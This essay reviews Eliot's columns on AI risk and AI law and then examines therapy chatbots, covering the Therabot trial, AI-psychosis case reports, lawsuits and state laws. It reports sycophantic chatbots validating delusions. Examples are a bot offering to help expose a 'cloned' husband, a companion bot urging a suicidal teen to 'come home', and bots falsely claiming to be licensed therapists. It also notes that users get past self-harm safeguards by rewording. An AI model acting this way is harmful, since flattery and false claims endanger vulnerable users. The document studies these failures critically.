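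Eliot's fullest remarks on catastrophe concern the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which people ask a superintelligent AI to make paperclips and it uses up the world's resources to make as many as possible. In some versions it kills everyone to stop them from interfering. Eliot advised taking such stories with "a grain of salt", because they imagine an enormously intelligent machine that behaves stupidly. He supported this with a passage by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the "Singularity Paradox", the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense".

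This is a weak argument. The machine could know that people never wanted this many paperclips and still keep making them, because its goal is paperclips and not human approval. The Yampolskiy passage doesn't support Eliot much either, since it describes the paradox as the main reason researchers give for thinking humanity might be in danger.

In a column for lawyers, *Fabled paperclip maximizer saga elicits AI and law lessons* (2021), Eliot noted that critics find parts of the story far-fetched but said that it still had useful lessons, including for law.

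Eliot comes closest to addressing the problem of giving AI good values in another column, *Infusing the dualism of both law and morality into AI* (2020). He expected conflicts between law and morality to become a problem for AI designed to follow both. An AI working for a landlord, for example, might find that an eviction was lawful but cruel. Such conflicts concern which values an AI should have, rather than how engineers could make sure it has them. The available sources do not establish Eliot's views on that technical problem, the probability of human extinction, shutting AGI down or legal personhood for AI.

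### "AI for Bad" and the rules he expected

Eliot's law columns on harmful AI are mostly about ordinary software. In *Adapting our laws to rein in AI* (2021), he told readers that he meant systems already in use, not the AI of science fiction. He said some of these systems had "undue biases" and discriminatory practices, and he described a movement to revise the law so that AI would respect human rights.

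Two months earlier, in *Bad artificial intelligence will be a lawyering goldmine* (2021), he had paired "AI for Good", meaning systems built for a worthy purpose, with "AI for Bad". He stressed that no AI was sentient, so the labels referred to the people who built and released the systems. He expected new regulation of bad AI, with financial and possibly criminal penalties for the companies that offered it, and a growing need for lawyers who specialised in AI.

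He was right about the financial penalties, though it was not a daring forecast. Gless's *Introduction to Human–Robot Interaction and Procedural Issues in Criminal Justice* dates the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act to 21 April 2021, fifteen days before Eliot's column appeared. The European Union adopted the Act in 2024, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. There is less evidence so far for the criminal penalties, which he called only possible, since the penalties that the Act itself sets for companies are fines.

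Much of the US activity has come from the states, which have kept regulating AI despite the Trump administration's efforts to stop them, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review. Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. These laws fit Eliot's view that responsibility lies with people, since they make it harder for a company to blame its software as a separate party.

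Some of the pressure on AI companies and their customers has not required a general AI law. California kept Waymo off its freeways by changing the company's permit. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court punished the lawyers who had relied on ChatGPT, not the company that made it. Eliot forecast new rules for the makers of AI and gave less weight to what officials and judges could do with their existing powers.

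Eliot did foresee the difficulty of defining AI. In *Dissecting a legally opined definition of artificial intelligence* (2020), he warned lawyers that it is much harder than it seems. Too broad a definition would cover ordinary spreadsheets, while one tied to a particular technique would soon become outdated, as the examples in his own scale did.

The "goldmine" is harder to assess. Different rules in Europe and in each American state should mean more work for lawyers who understand AI, as Eliot expected. But the summary of *Lawyers wary of AI are missing the big picture* (2022) suggests the opposite, since clients presumably need fewer lawyers if AI lets each one do more. Judging by the title, Eliot seems to have raised this worry to answer it. There could be both more work for a few specialists and less for lawyers who draft routine documents.

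In *Qualms about the deskilling of lawyers due to AI and the law* (2021), Eliot treated the replacement of lawyers by machines as a distant prospect. He saw a nearer danger for most lawyers, which was that relying on AI might gradually make them worse at law. This loss of skill would also weaken his own Turing test, which depends on human experts good enough to identify the machine.

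## Chatbots as mental health advisers

Eliot also writes about people who use generative AI for help with their mental health. Unlike a lawyer, who can check an AI-written brief before filing it, these users usually have nobody to check the chatbot's answers.

### What Eliot finds promising and what worries him

The evidence about Eliot's position is limited mainly to the titles and one-line summaries of his newsletter posts. The publisher describes his book *Disrupting Mental Health Therapy Via Generative AI* (2023) as offering insights into the subject but gives no conclusions.

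Most of the uses Eliot presents favourably are everyday ones. In his summaries, he wrote that generative AI can give people a pep talk after a holiday and help them stay frugal and cope with returning to the office. He also called a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, an "important new study".

Eliot's clearest warning is a March 2025 post, "Don't Let AI Overtake Your Mind", whose summary describes AI as a possible "habit or obsession for some people". In April he wrote that AI was "freely giving mental health advice across all of DSM-5", the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. The manual covers everything from mild anxiety to conditions as serious as schizophrenia, but the summary does not assess the quality of the advice. He also wrote about scammers who use AI to impersonate people and about people who learn to trick AI that detects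 emotions.

### The case for chatbots

The strongest argument for chatbots is that most people who need a therapist cannot get one. Nick Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, made this argument in an interview summarised by CTBH, a Dartmouth research centre. Even the best-served parts of the United States have about 35 providers for every 100,000 people, and about a third of those 100,000 will have a mental disorder in a given year. That is more than 900 potential patients for each provider. Not all of them need therapy, but no therapist could see even half that many.

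The psychiatrist Allen Frances, who led an earlier edition of the manual, makes a broader case for chatbots, although he thinks they threaten his profession. In *Warning*, Frances (2025) wrote that the recent chatbot therapy sessions he had reviewed were all good and some were brilliant. Chatbots are available at any hour, cost little or nothing and can draw on earlier sessions. People may also tell a chatbot things they would be ashamed to tell a person. He expects chatbots to help most users, those with everyday problems or milder disorders, and Eliot's pep talks deal with problems of this kind. Frances admits he relied mostly on intuition and experience because researchers had run few controlled trials.

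### The Therabot trial

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, reported one of those few. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, many of whom had more than one of these. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks with daily prompts, and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group could then keep using it without prompts for another four weeks.

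*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf, gives the results by condition. The depression results are scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. The other results are effect sizes, meaning the difference between the two groups divided by the spread of scores. An effect size of 0.8 or more is usually considered large.

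| Condition | Measure | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Average fall in PHQ-9 score | 6.13 with Therabot, 2.63 on the waiting list | 7.93 with Therabot, 4.22 on the waiting list |
| Generalised anxiety | Effect size | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Eating disorder risk | Effect size for weight concerns | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The Therabot group's PHQ-9 scores fell by more than five points, which is enough to matter to a patient. But the waiting-list group improved too, so access to Therabot accounts for only about 3.5 points of the fall at four weeks. The eight-week result for weight concerns is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 (almost no effect) to 1.18 (a very large effect).

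Even the 3.5 points may not come from the therapy. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while chatbot users get attention, daily reminders and a reason to hope. Torous and Cipriani (2025), in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, point out that almost any treatment beats a waiting list, so the trial shows that chatbot therapy is feasible, not that it is effective. They suggest comparing a therapy chatbot with a "digital placebo", such as a chatbot that talks about the weather. Heinz and colleagues also want future trials to give the control group something to do.

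The trial provides even less evidence about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Therabot's developers spent more than 100,000 hours on it and trained it on therapy dialogues selected by experts. Staff also reviewed its replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff had to correct Therabot only about once for every 2,000 messages, but someone using ChatGPT alone has no staff to correct its replies.

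Although the American Psychological Association had recently warned the public about unregulated therapy bots, its director for health care innovation, Vaile Wright, praised Therabot in MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) for its basis in psychological science and the experts who helped create it.

### The case against

Psychiatrists' main complaint is that general-purpose chatbots agree with users too readily. Developers train them partly on users' reactions, and users tend to like answers that support what they already think. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, argues that this training favours what people want to hear over what is safe. Researchers call the resulting flattery sycophancy. It does little harm to someone who wants encouragement to save money,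 but it could do a lot of harm to someone who believes strangers are following them.

Psychiatrists at Columbia University wrote prompts that showed clear signs of delusion and gave them to several versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here's Why* (2026), the chatbots responded appropriately only about half the time, and the free versions did worst. In one prompt, an imaginary woman was convinced that a clone had replaced her husband, and ChatGPT offered to help her "spot the clues" and plan how to expose him.

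Chatbots have also handled crises badly. The editorial reports that users can get past safeguards against self-harm by changing their wording slightly or by continuing to talk. Its main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2024. Transcripts show him becoming depressed while talking to an AI companion, which asked him to "come home" when it should have directed him to crisis services. Some chatbots have also claimed to be licensed therapists and promised users confidentiality, although the companies' privacy policies let them use the conversations for training and marketing.

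Frances thinks these faults make chatbots dangerous for a minority of users, including people with psychosis, bipolar disorder, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Warnings on the product won't keep those people away.

### What case reports show about AI psychosis

"AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Eliot's warning about obsession came shortly before a wave of press reports on AI psychosis in mid-2025, but obsession is different from delusion. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard had already raised the possibility of chatbot-induced delusions in 2023.

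Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published one of the first detailed cases. A 26-year-old medical professional had depression and anxiety but no history of psychosis, and took a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and reassured her, "You're not crazy." Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication.

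Ms A's delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. In drug safety, if a symptom disappears when a patient stops a drug and returns when the patient restarts it, that is good evidence that the drug is responsible. Ms A's relapse looks similar, but the chatbot's effect cannot be separated from the effects of the stimulant and another period of poor sleep. She had also used ChatGPT for some time after leaving hospital before the delusions returned, and the second time they arose largely without its encouragement.

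The chat logs are the most valuable part of the report because they record what ChatGPT wrote as the delusion formed, so nobody has to rely on Ms A's memory. They support the view of Pierre and colleagues that ChatGPT helped the delusion develop, but they cannot establish whether she would have become psychotic without it.

Other cases have the same difficulty. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but whose episode had a drug-related explanation. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week.

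Case reports cannot show how common the problem is either. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year, according to Columbia Magazine. If chatbot users developed these disorders at the same rate as everyone else, at least 12,000 of every hundred million users would do so each year by coincidence, and some would bring their delusions to a chatbot. To find out whether chatbots add to that number, researchers would have to compare heavy users with similar people who rarely use them.

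The most plausible view for now is that chatbots can worsen psychosis in people already at risk. The Columbia researchers suspect this, and see no reason to think that chatbot use alone causes psychosis. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes that a user's vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's flattery and false statements, though it describes this mechanism as provisional. Even if chatbots harm only people already at risk, they could do a great deal of harm, because many such people do not know they are at risk.

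### Illinois and the laws that followed

In August 2025 Illinois restricted AI in psychotherapy through Public Act 104-0054. *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104-0054*, by Szoke, Pridgen and Held, explains that AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with patients or detect their emotions, even if the patient consents. Therapists may still use it for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, and for drafting notes from recorded sessions if the patient agrees in writing. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

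Some uses fall in between. Software that listens to a session and alerts the therapist to a possible risk of suicide may be illegally detecting an emotional state. The Act also has no explicit exemption for research and no way for a tool to be approved based on evidence that it works. Szoke and colleagues think patients should be able to choose a tool supported by strong evidence.

The Act may do little about the chatbots that worry psychiatrists most. It defines therapeutic communication as happening "in a clinical or professional setting", which seems to leave out a person talking to ChatGPT at home. A company that offered Therabot as therapy would be in more legal trouble than one whose general-purpose chatbot people used for therapy.

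Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counted six states with laws on the subject by late October 2026. Moen's page belongs to an app maker, but it links to the official text of each law. Rhode Island closely copied Illinois's law in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version that month. Nevada bars companies from presenting AI as a therapist or programming it specifically to provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and bars companies from selling what users type. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, includes Colorado and Maine, which Moen does not, and omits Utah. Ruder also counts Tennessee as a state with a ban, but according to Moen, Tennessee only forbids advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional.

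General-purpose chatbots are more likely to fall under a second group of laws, which cover "companion" chatbots. Moen counted twelve of these in eleven states. The laws require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to tell users that they are talking to an AI. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that New York went further in October 2026. From 1 January 2027, the state will prohibit a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to anyone under 18.

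Eight states sued OpenAI that same month under existing consumer protection laws. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions and gave them dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and that no system could be perfect. Florida had sued in June, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of cases. In one, reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

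These are allegations, and the private plaintiffs will face the same difficulty in establishing cause as the psychiatrists. The states' claims that OpenAI deceived customers may be easier to prove, since they depend more on what the company told people about safety than on why a particular person became ill.

### What divides the two sides

Critics often compare chatbots with a competent therapist, who would notice a delusion and not encourage it, while supporters compare them with no care at all, which is what many people would otherwise get. The supporters' comparison is the right one for someone with mild depression and no prospect of a therapist. The Therabot trial compared its chatbot with a waiting list, which is close to that person's real alternative, so the trial is more useful than its critics allow. Torous and Cipriani themselves say that a chatbot no better than a digital placebo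 would still be impressive.

For someone who is becoming psychotic, a chatbot that offers to investigate a user's claim that her husband has been cloned could easily be worse than nothing, so the supporters' comparison does not justify using one in such cases. Frances would leave milder problems to chatbots and severe ones to people. This is sensible in principle, but people with either kind of problem can use ChatGPT, and it cannot reliably tell them apart.

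The remaining disagreement is therefore over whether developers can make general-purpose chatbots safe enough for everyone who will use them. Newer models show some signs of progress. Ms A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate" than the model she had used before her first episode, and Torous and Cipriani report that it did significantly better than earlier versions on a test of health conversations. But the Columbia team found poor responses in every version it tested, including paid ones. Therabot's staff could review the replies to 106 people, but no company could do that for hundreds of millions. Developers would need to show that their safeguards work without supervision, especially in long conversations, where they have tended to fail.
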